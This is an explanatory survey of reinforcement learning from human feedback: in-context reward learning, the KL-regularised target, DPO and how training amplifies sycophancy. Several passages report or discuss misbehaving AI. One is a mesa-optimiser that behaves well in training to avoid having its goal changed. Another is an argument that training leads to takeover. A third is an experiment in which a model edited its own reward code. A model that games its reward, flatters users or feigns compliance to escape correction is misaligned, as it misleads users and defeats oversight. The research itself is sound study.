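Song and colleagues think that general-purpose language models can already do reinforcement learning while they answer. They repeatedly asked a model to attempt a task, adding each attempt and its numerical reward to the next prompt. The instructions alternated between asking for something new and asking for the best response given the earlier scores. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 Game of 24 puzzles within 50 attempts per puzzle. Best-of-n, which draws its attempts independently, solved 49%, even though the researchers let it use the true answers to pick the best attempt. GPT-4.1 itself generated the rewards in the prompt by rating each step from 0 to 3 for how promising it looked.

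That is a large gain, but it doesn't show that the rewards caused it. A prompt that contains 49 earlier attempts differs from an empty one in many ways besides the rewards. Song and colleagues report that performance fell when the reward was absent, and that a version told only to explore, without rewards, did much worse. But that version also had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

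Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, changed the scores shown with a model's earlier attempts. They gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model short programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, and a text game about school science experiments. The prompt contained either the true rewards, flipped rewards, random rewards or no rewards. With flipped rewards, a program that had passed 90% of its tests appeared with a score of 10%. All four versions beat a model that saw no earlier attempts, and their learning curves were close together, although flipping the rewards should have ruined performance if the model were learning from them. The flipped version did come out slightly below the true one on the programming problems.

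The next experiment tested six models on 60 programming problems. The prompt contained the same five earlier attempts each time, and only their scores changed. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over working without the earlier attempts. Another 133 improved, but did no better with the true scores than with random or flipped ones. Only 14, or 3.9%, improved and did best with the true scores. The test is somewhat harsh because it counts ties as evidence that the scores have no effect, even when a model solves a problem completely with any scores and so can't do better with the true ones.

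A further experiment compared the programs the model wrote with ten earlier attempts. The table gives the share of outputs that matched the worst attempt and the share that matched any of the ten.

| What the prompt contained | Matched the worst attempt | Matched any attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Ten attempts, no scores | 3.1% | 34.3% |
| Ten attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 30.5% |
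| Ten attempts, all scored 0 | 2.3% | 27.6% |

True scores had a small effect in the same direction as reinforcement learning, making the worst attempt a little less frequent and the best a little more frequent. But the model was still more than three times as likely to repeat the worst attempt as if it had never seen it, whereas in RLHF a bad score makes a reply less probable than before. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list, with the same score, raised its share from 3.0% to 13.2%, a much bigger effect than any change in reward had.

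Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate what the prompt contains, in line with earlier findings that examples can help even when their labels are random. When they replaced the attempts with written summaries, only about 12% of outputs matched an earlier attempt. They leave open whether their conclusions about improvement extend to methods that use such summaries, and they didn't test models above 100 billion parameters. They also didn't repeat the experiment by Song and colleagues whose result is hardest to explain as imitation. In that experiment, a model wrote abstracts for scientific papers published after its training data ended, and its scores for overlap with the real abstracts kept rising over 200 rounds, while best-of-n soon levelled off. Together, the two papers suggest that language models can use a reward in the prompt, but that other features of the text easily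 outweigh it, at least in the smaller models.

A misleading label can make a model choose badly even in a very simple game. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) asked models to choose repeatedly among three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25 points, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. They measured regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the options had meaningless names like "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16, about the same as the 0.15 of a standard algorithm for the problem. Its regret fell to 0 when the best option was labelled "Highest" and rose to 0.79 when the worst option had that label. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo 3.1 chose the worst option every time, for a regret of 1.00.

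Qwen3-32B did learn from the payoffs when the options had meaningless names, but it did not reliably favor observed reward over a suggestive name. The models also explored far more when all the payoffs were negative, even though the gaps between the options were the same. The word "Highest" would not affect a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but a language model receives both the name and the payoff as text and has learned associations with each.

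Older chat models gained little from experience in less artificial tasks. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 play five rounds of Twenty Questions and write themselves a strategy. The models' scores then rose by 4 to 6%. The same approach did not improve Claude's score on a set of competition maths problems, and it lowered the other two models' scores. Eight people who played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions improved faster than the models. Those models are now well out of date, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

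Developers can train for this ability. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), Lin, Zhu and colleagues gave a model three tries at each of many games, including Wordle and Minesweeper. They kept the record of earlier tries in the context and rewarded the model for the number of successes, so using an early try to gather information could increase the reward by helping later tries succeed. They then froze the weights and tested the model on two games it had never trained on. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter version succeeded on its third try.

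| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on single tries | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Training across three tries | 0.55 | 0.59 |

On Mastermind, ordinary reinforcement learning left the model slightly worse at using its earlier tries, while training across tries more than doubled its success. In one maze, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had gone up from the same spot before and failed, so it would explore to the right this time. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a similar method. In both methods, reinforcement learning changed the weights beforehand. The model then adapted to a new game by reading the record of its earlier tries, with no further change to its weights.

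### Does a trained model search for something?

In ordinary deployment, a model's weights don't change while it answers. Anyone with access to the servers can check this by comparing the stored numbers before and after a conversation. It is much harder to find out whether the network carries out some search internally or represents reward as a goal, because both depend on what the fixed weights compute. People sometimes argue that a model trained on reward must want reward, and so must be pursuing it whenever it answers, but this treats weight updates, internal search and having reward as a goal as the same thing.

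*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument about internal search. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches for good weights. The paper argues that the network found by training could also be an optimiser, which it calls a mesa-optimiser, and that this network's objective may differ from the one used in training. It compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success, although humans plan and act for the sake of many other things.

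"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that training is likely to favour search when tasks vary widely. A network can't store a good response to every situation, and a compact procedure that works out a response may do better than a huge collection of rules. If a network did contain such a procedure, good behaviour in training wouldn't reveal its objective, because many objectives lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks. The paper's most worrying case is a network that understands it is in training and behaves well to keep its objective from being changed.

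Matthew Barnett argued in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020) that much of the danger doesn't depend on search, because a large set of learned rules could steer competently towards the wrong outcome in unfamiliar situations without comparing plans. This is a good reason not to treat purposeful behaviour as proof of an internal optimiser, and it means that finding no search inside a network wouldn't show that it is safe.

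There is direct evidence that at least one network does something like search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela as it chose moves in a single pass, without the program's usual external search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, and interfering with that activity made its choice of move worse. The evidence for language models is less direct. Lin and colleagues cite mathematical analyses that describe in-context learning as a kind of optimisation within the network's pass over the text, but such analyses mostly concern small networks and simple problems. A single pass also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of search it can contain. A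 reasoning model can take more steps by writing them out, and people can read at least some of them.

### Does it want reward?

A network could search internally for something other than reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that we shouldn't think of reward as a goal that training gives an agent. In the policy gradient methods he has in mind, reward is a number that determines how strongly an update reinforces whatever computation produced the action, and the policy need not represent that number.

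Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations active at those moments, which deal with rubbish, bins and grasping. Later the robot may learn that the button exists and what it does. This knowledge gives it no reason to seize the button, because nothing has yet reinforced decisions aimed at getting the button pressed. If it seized the button by chance and reward followed, the next update would reinforce doing so. Turner therefore doesn't expect training to produce a reward-seeking agent by default, but allows that it could.

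RLHF fits his description of the mechanism. The advantage multiplies a gradient and is never an input to the language model. In some other reinforcement learning systems, predicted reward is part of what the agent optimises when it acts. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays chess and Go, predicts rewards and outcomes and uses the predictions to choose among possible moves.

Ajeya Cotra argued the other side in the same month, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Human raters make mistakes, so the reply that earns the highest score isn't always the honest or helpful one. Where they differ, a model that works out what will score well earns a higher score than one that simply tries to be helpful, and training reinforces its behaviour. As models come to understand how their training works, they become better able to model the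 rater. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a short blog post, makes the related argument that heavy reinforcement learning favours whatever strategies earn reward, even if they resemble no human character. Its evidence is that reasoning traces can become less readable under such training. That is a sign of unfamiliar strategies, but an unreadable trace needn't have anything to do with reward.

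Turner and Cotra agree that training reinforces behaviour that scores well, but they disagree about which computation is likely to be producing that behaviour when it is reinforced. If a model already predicts what the rater will think, an update can strengthen that computation, and Turner's mechanism then leads to Cotra's conclusion. So it matters what the model already represents when reinforcement learning begins. A model trained on a great deal of text about AI training starts with more of the relevant concepts than a robot that represents only rubbish and bins.

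Experiments can distinguish the possibilities by separating reward from the things that usually accompany it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin, the only source of reward, always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Training on reward had produced a skilled agent that pursued something correlated with the reward.

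The results for language models are less reassuring. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery. They then gave it a task with access to the code that calculated its reward. It altered that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. The rate is tiny and the setting was artificial, but the model had not been trained to edit its reward. The result is therefore some evidence that training on easier forms of gaming can generalise to acting on the reward itself. It doesn't show whether the model represented reward as a goal or had learned a broader habit of exploiting loopholes in tasks.

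## What output distribution is the training aiming for?

The RLHF objective adds up reward and subtracts β for every nat of KL divergence from the reference model. For each prompt, exactly one output distribution maximises it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The target probability of each reply is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing these products by their total, $Z$, makes the probabilities sum to 1.

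Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, and only three replies are possible.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure: 4, 9, 17, 23, 31, 40." | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| "I can't tell you that." | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.052 |
| "I don't know, because the draw is random." | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.946 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which turn the reference probabilities into 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives the target distribution. The third reply has the highest reward but isn't the most probable, because its reference probability is so low. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and the third reply has almost all of the probability.

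### Why this distribution is the best one

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the formula in a few lines. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt, with any policy π, cancels the reference model and leaves

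$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so only π\* maximises the objective. Maximising the RLHF objective is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to this target.

In the lottery example at β = 1, the reference model has an average reward of 0.50 and no penalty, so it scores 0.50. A model that always gave the third reply would have an average reward of 2 but a penalty of ln 10, or 2.30, so it would score −0.30. The target scores 0.77. At β = 0.25, always giving the third reply scores 1.42, just below the target's 1.44.

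Physicists use a formula of the same form for the probabilities of a system's states, with negative energy in place of reward and temperature in place of β. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) uses this correspondence to analyse trained language models. β isn't the decoding temperature. Changing the decoding temperature can't change which next token is most likely, but the reward can reverse the order of the replies, as it does in the table.

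Real prompts have far too many possible replies for anyone to compute $Z$, but it cancels when comparing two of them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

A reply that is a million times less probable than another under the reference model becomes equally probable under the target distribution if its reward is higher by β ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8β. With β = 0.1, the default in DPO, that is a difference of about 1.4 points. If two replies have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trace part of the lost variety in trained models to these two properties of the target in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

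### The same target, one token at a time

A language model computes next-token distributions, and the target over whole replies fixes those too. Let $s$ be the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and define its value as

$$V(s) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[ e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \big]$$

The expectation is over all the ways the reference model might finish the reply. $V(s)$ lies between the average and the best reward of those continuations. In the lottery example, replies beginning with "I" have an average reward of 1.25 under the reference model and a best reward of 2. The value after "I" is 1.36 at β = 1 and 1.67 at β = 0.25.

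Adding up the target probabilities of every reply that begins with $s$ gives the reference model's probability of $s$ times $e^{V(s)/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. The probability of the next token $a$ is the total for replies that begin with $s$ followed by $a$, divided by the total for replies that begin with $s$. This gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{(V(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$$

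The target therefore makes a token more probable than before if writing it raises the value, and less probable if it lowers the value.

Each word in the example counts as one token. At β = 1, the value before the first token is 0.77. Writing "Sure" lowers it to 0, because the only reply that begins that way has a reward of 0, and writing "I" raises it to 1.36. From the reference model to the target, the probability of "Sure" falls from 0.6 to 0.28, and the probability of "I" rises from 0.4 to 0.72. After "I", the reference model continues with "can't" 75% of the time and the target 52%. The target's probability for the second reply is therefore 0.722 × 0.525 = 0.379, as in the table.

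The reward model scored only finished replies, but training also changed the first token's probability. Replies that began with "I" kept scoring above average, so the updates made "I" more probable. Calculating $V(s)$ exactly would require going through every possible continuation. If training succeeds, though, the network gives "I" a probability of roughly 0.72 in an ordinary pass, without looking ahead or using a reward model.

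A footnote in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes this sort of training as "compiling system 2 into system 1", comparing it to turning slow deliberation into a fast habit. The paper's own models do look ahead. They generate possible continuations and take them into account before choosing a token, and on several tasks they outperformed ordinary transformers with more parameters. Lookahead can help a network that hasn't learned the right next-token probabilities, but is unnecessary once it has.

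Some training methods use the value formula directly. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) uses both $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the only reward comes at the end, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the state reached by writing $a$. Given the reference model, any two of the optimal policy, $Q$ and $V$ determine the third. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) obtains all three from the language model's logits.

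### Reward as evidence

We can also get the target distribution by drawing replies from the reference model and accepting each one with probability $e^{(r-2)/\beta}$. Subtracting 2, the highest reward in the lottery example, keeps this probability at or below 1 and doesn't affect the target, because only differences in reward matter. At β = 1, we accept the three replies 14%, 37% and 100% of the time. Out of 1,000 draws, about 600 are the first reply, 300 the second and 100 the third, and we accept about 81, 110 and 100 of them. These make up 28%, 38% and 34% of the accepted replies, the same proportions as in the target distribution.

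This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The reference model supplies the prior (the probabilities before the evidence), the judge's acceptance is the evidence, and the target is the posterior (the revised probabilities). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use this equivalence to explain the KL penalty, which practitioners had often treated as a stabilising trick. A smaller β corresponds to a stricter judge. At β = 0.25, the judge accepts the first reply 0.03% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time. The equivalence concerns the distribution that training aims at, so it doesn't imply that a trained network performs Bayesian reasoning about its raters.

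Without the KL penalty, the objective is just the average reward. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the best policy puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward. In the lottery example, always giving the third reply yields an average reward of 2, and any chance of giving another reply lowers that average. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that a perfect reward function would not prevent it. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and more repetitive.

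They also point out that a related method, Generative Distributional Control, trains a model towards a chosen target distribution by minimising the KL divergence in the other direction. It gets results comparable to RLHF, although its objective isn't equivalent to maximising a reward. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for it. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching. Distribution matching also covers targets such as the one for the rule "never swear", which gives every reply with a swear word probability zero and rescales the rest. RLHF can't aim for exactly this target with a finite reward, because no finite reward can bring a probability all the way to zero.

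Whether collapse is a fault depends on what the model is for. Someone who asks for a drug dose presumably wants the best answer every time, not a sample from a range of plausible ones. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in translation and summarisation. But they argue that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most probable output is often poor.

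The usual reward model scores one reply at a time, so a developer who wants variety can't use it to reward ten different poems over ten copies of the best one. In the standard objective, only the KL term depends on how probability is spread across replies. It is a crude substitute for a preference about variety because it protects whatever variety the reference model had, good or bad.

### Reaching the target without a sampling loop

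The rearranged formula expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy. In the lottery example at β = 1, the term $\beta \ln (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 for the three replies. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by β ln $Z$, which is 0.77 here. Anyone who has both the optimal policy and the reference model can therefore recover the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt.

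DPO is based on this relation. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so the constant cancels, and with it the impossible sum over all replies. Rafailov and colleagues replace the reward in the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-ratio:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

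As before, $y_w$ is the reply a person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. For each pair, the training software runs both replies through the model and the reference model, adds up each reply's token log-probabilities under each model, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. The model generates no text during this training. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes, the method uses the same preference pairs as RLHF.

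At the first step, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The update then raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward implied by the log-ratio. The factor $\sigma$ is 0.5 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Without this weighting, training can ruin the model. Rafailov and colleagues show a summary from such a run that repeats the word "when" dozens of times.

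β plays the same role as in RLHF. To represent a preference that people express 73% of the time, the implied rewards must differ by 1. With β = 0.1, the ratio between the two replies' probabilities must then change by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

In tests on film-review sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO. RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes people's choices, the comparisons cover enough of the possible replies, and the network is flexible enough. With a limited set of pairs, the two methods can produce different output distributions. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred reply becomes less probable, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls faster. The freed probability goes to replies that nobody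 compared. RLHF would sample and score some of these, which may be part of the reason RLOO beat DPO in the comparisons described earlier.

Another difficulty arises when only one person has judged a pair, and only once. The data then make the preference look certain, so the loss on that pair keeps falling however far apart the model pushes the two replies, and β no longer sets a stopping point.

### What happens to any trait of the replies

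People usually want to know what training does to some trait, such as the length of replies or how often they agree with the user. Let $g(x,y)$ measure the trait. When β is very large, the target is almost the same as the reference model, and as 1/β grows, the target moves towards the highest-scoring replies. The average of the trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(g, r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]$$

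The covariance is positive if replies with more of the trait tend to score higher. The result follows because raising 1/β by a tiny amount δ multiplies each reply's weight by about $1 + \delta r$. After renormalising, each reply's probability has changed by δ times that probability times the amount by which the reply's reward exceeds the average. Multiplying each change by that reply's $g$ and summing gives δ times the covariance.

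In the lottery example, the trait of beginning with "I" averages 0.4 under the reference model. The reward averages 0.5, and so does the product of the two, because every reply with a positive reward begins with "I". The covariance is therefore 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. With β = 10, the rule predicts that the chance of "I" will rise by about 0.3/10 = 0.03, from 0.40 to 0.43. The full formula gives 0.431.

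If the trait is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance and can't be negative, so a smaller β never lowers the target's average reward. The average of any other trait can change direction as β shrinks. For example, the probability of the second lottery reply rises from 0.30 to 0.38 near β = 1, then falls to 0.05 at β = 0.25. It rises while the reply's reward is above the average, and falls once the third reply has become probable enough to push the average above that reward.

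A trait can increase in the target distribution without being the cause of the reward. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and accurate replies happen to be longer than inaccurate ones. Length then has a positive covariance with reward, so the target shifts toward longer replies.

### Sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the covariance result and apply it to models that agree with users' mistaken beliefs. The trait $g$ is 1 if a reply endorses a false belief expressed in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. For a yes-or-no trait like this, they also derive the total change exactly, at any strength of optimisation:

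$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the reference model's chance of agreeing, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing replies, and $m_0$ is the same average over its other replies. If the reference model almost always corrects the error, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and training hardly changes how often the model agrees, unless the reward strongly favours agreement. The formula allows the most change on questions where the reference model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the error.

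Weak optimisation shifts the model toward the group of replies with the higher average reward. The highest scores matter most under strong optimisation, because $e^{r/\beta}$ magnifies them. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of the shift reverses. As a numerical example, suppose the reference model agrees half the time and every agreeing reply scores 1. Of the correcting replies, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5.

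| β | Chance that the target agrees with the error |
|---|---|
| Very large | 50% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 3% |

Moderate optimisation makes this model more sycophantic, but strong optimisation removes almost all of its sycophancy. The opposite can also happen if a few agreeing replies score extremely well.

Optimisation amplifies a tilt in the reward but doesn't create one, so Shapira and colleagues look for the source in the human comparisons. For each pair of an agreeing reply and a correcting one, they take the log-odds that raters choose agreement, then average over pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices and there is unlimited data, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. It can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten and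 1% of the time on the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward favours correction on average.

Raters might favour agreement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Based on the second explanation, the paper conjectures, but doesn't test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.

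Shapira and colleagues measured how often existing reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them. They used trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with instructions to agree and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored them all with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, with similar results across the three reward models. Some of the gap could reflect style, because the instructions may also have changed the tone of the replies, for instance by making the agreeing ones more encouraging.

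They then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and used best-of-n to choose replies from a different model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained version of that model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version over the full set of prompts. This can happen even if agreement scores lower on most prompts, because the overall change depends on the sizes of the covariances as well as their signs. But the PPO comparison covers only one pair of models, so the experiment tests the theory more directly for best-of-n than for RLHF.

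The covariance result also helps explain how a change in the mix of rewards can make a model flatter its users, as happened with GPT-4o. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, its covariance with agreement is the same weighted sum of the signals' covariances with agreement. Giving more weight to a signal that favours agreement can therefore turn the total covariance from negative to positive, even if none of the signals has changed.

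As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every reply that endorses the error. The smallest deduction that stops sycophancy from rising is β ln($m_1/m_0$), or zero if that is negative. Of all the distributions in which sycophancy doesn't rise, the one this deduction produces is the closest to the ordinary RLHF target in KL divergence. They haven't trained a model this way. Doing so would require a reliable automatic test for agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect test might learn to agree in ways that the test misses. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy under best-of-n with a similar deduction.

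### Why real models fall short of the target

Algorithms such as PPO approximate the target only if they run close to convergence, and real runs may stop well before that. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the target gives a typical reply the same probability as one that scores one point higher on the reward model but is $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹, times less probable under the reference model. Training on 256,000 sampled replies would never produce such a reply unless a series of smaller improvements led there. The length of the run and the size of the update steps can therefore limit the change as much as β does.

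Even unlimited training might not reach the target, because the network may be unable to represent it. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat choosing a target and approximating it as separate problems, either of which can fail. Suppose the prompt is a 600-digit number, and the reward is 1 for its correct prime factors and 0 for anything else. For a very small β, the target is easy to write down and puts almost all its probability on the right answer. Sampling from it would mean factoring the number, and no one knows how to build a network that does this in the time it takes to write a reply. The derivation also treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share the same weights, so an update for one can move the model away from the target for another.

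Some recipes, particularly for RLVR, drop the KL term. This isn't quite the same as making β very small. Suppose a program gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled, so a right answer that was ten times as common as another stays ten times as common. With β equal to zero, every distribution over right answers earns the maximum reward, so the model's final distribution depends on where it started, how large the updates were, and which right answers it sampled early.

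## How far does the trained model move from the one it started as?

A chat model and the base model it was trained from would choose the same next token at most points in a reply. The few points where they differ can determine whether the model answers at all and whether it works through a problem before answering. Researchers measure how far a model has moved by comparing it token by token with the model it started from, and by counting how many problems each model solves when given many attempts.

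### The same text through two models

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, with the base Llama-2-7B model. The chat model answered questions by greedy decoding. At each position in a reply, the researchers gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and recorded where it ranked the chat model's next token in the whole vocabulary. The table gives the averages over 1,000 questions.

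| Rank of the chat model's token under the base model | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| First | 77.7% |
| Second or third | 14.5% |
| Lower ("shifted") | 7.8% |

The base and chat models differed most at the start of a reply. The KL divergence between their next-token distributions fell as the reply went on, and soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice ranked better than fifth on average under the base model. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set a tone or organise a reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one example, the base model also ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first, and did the same for most of the details about the dog's weight and length.

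Lin and colleagues take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pre-training and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues had proposed the hypothesis earlier in 2023, after getting good results from SFT on only 1,000 examples.

Because Llama-2-chat went through both SFT and RLHF, the comparison can't show which of them caused the shifts. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, two chat models of the same size that went through SFT only, had a similarly small share of shifted tokens, and many of the shifted words were the same. Much of what this method detects can therefore occur without reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of RLHF, one would have to rank the final model's tokens under its own SFT checkpoint.

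*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on the same synthetic reasoning data with SFT and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Qwen3-4B's average score on maths benchmarks rose from 64.2 to 65.0 with SFT and to 69.0 with GRPO. The difference was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which rose from 54.5 to 63.0 with SFT and to 64.2 with GRPO. On general reasoning, that model scored slightly higher with SFT.

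*KARL* (2026), a Databricks paper on agents that search document collections, makes a similar comparison. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train two specialist models, then trained a third by SFT on the specialists' attempts. Merging several parallel attempts raised the third model's score from 69.1 to 75.3 on the two kinds of task it had trained on, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on four other kinds. A model trained directly with reinforcement learning gained from parallel attempts on both groups of tasks. Neither paper shows how much of the 7.8% comes from each stage, because accuracy doesn't measure which tokens changed.

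### Does a change in few tokens mean a superficial change?

A rank leaves out most of the information in a probability. Suppose the base model gives a token probability 0.4 and the next most likely token 0.3, while the chat model gives the first token 0.99. Both models rank that token first, so it counts as unshifted, yet the base model would sample something else 60% of the time. Over 20 such tokens, the chat model has an 82% chance of producing all of them, and the base model about one in 90 million. Ranks can also exaggerate a change. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.34 and 0.33, a shift of one percentage point is enough to swap them.

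This test also makes prediction easier for the base model by giving it the chat model's reply so far at every position. Lin and colleagues describe how a base model generating text on its own often repeats the question or produces new ones. Once a reply has begun with "Thank you for asking! The", the rest is much easier to predict, which is probably partly why the gap narrows as the reply goes on.

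Small differences also compound. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching the base model's first choice, a run of 20 tokens would match about 0.6% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real matches aren't independent. In a 200-token reply, the percentages in the table amount to about 45 tokens that the base model wouldn't have ranked first, 16 of them outside its top three. Writing alone, the base model would produce a different text from the first of those tokens onwards.

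*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) shows how much a few tokens can matter. A large base model wrote the reply, but a small chat model supplied the next word whenever the probability of the base model's top choice fell below a threshold. This changed about 10% of the tokens. The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, base | 10.0% |
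| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, base, with words from Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 48.5% |

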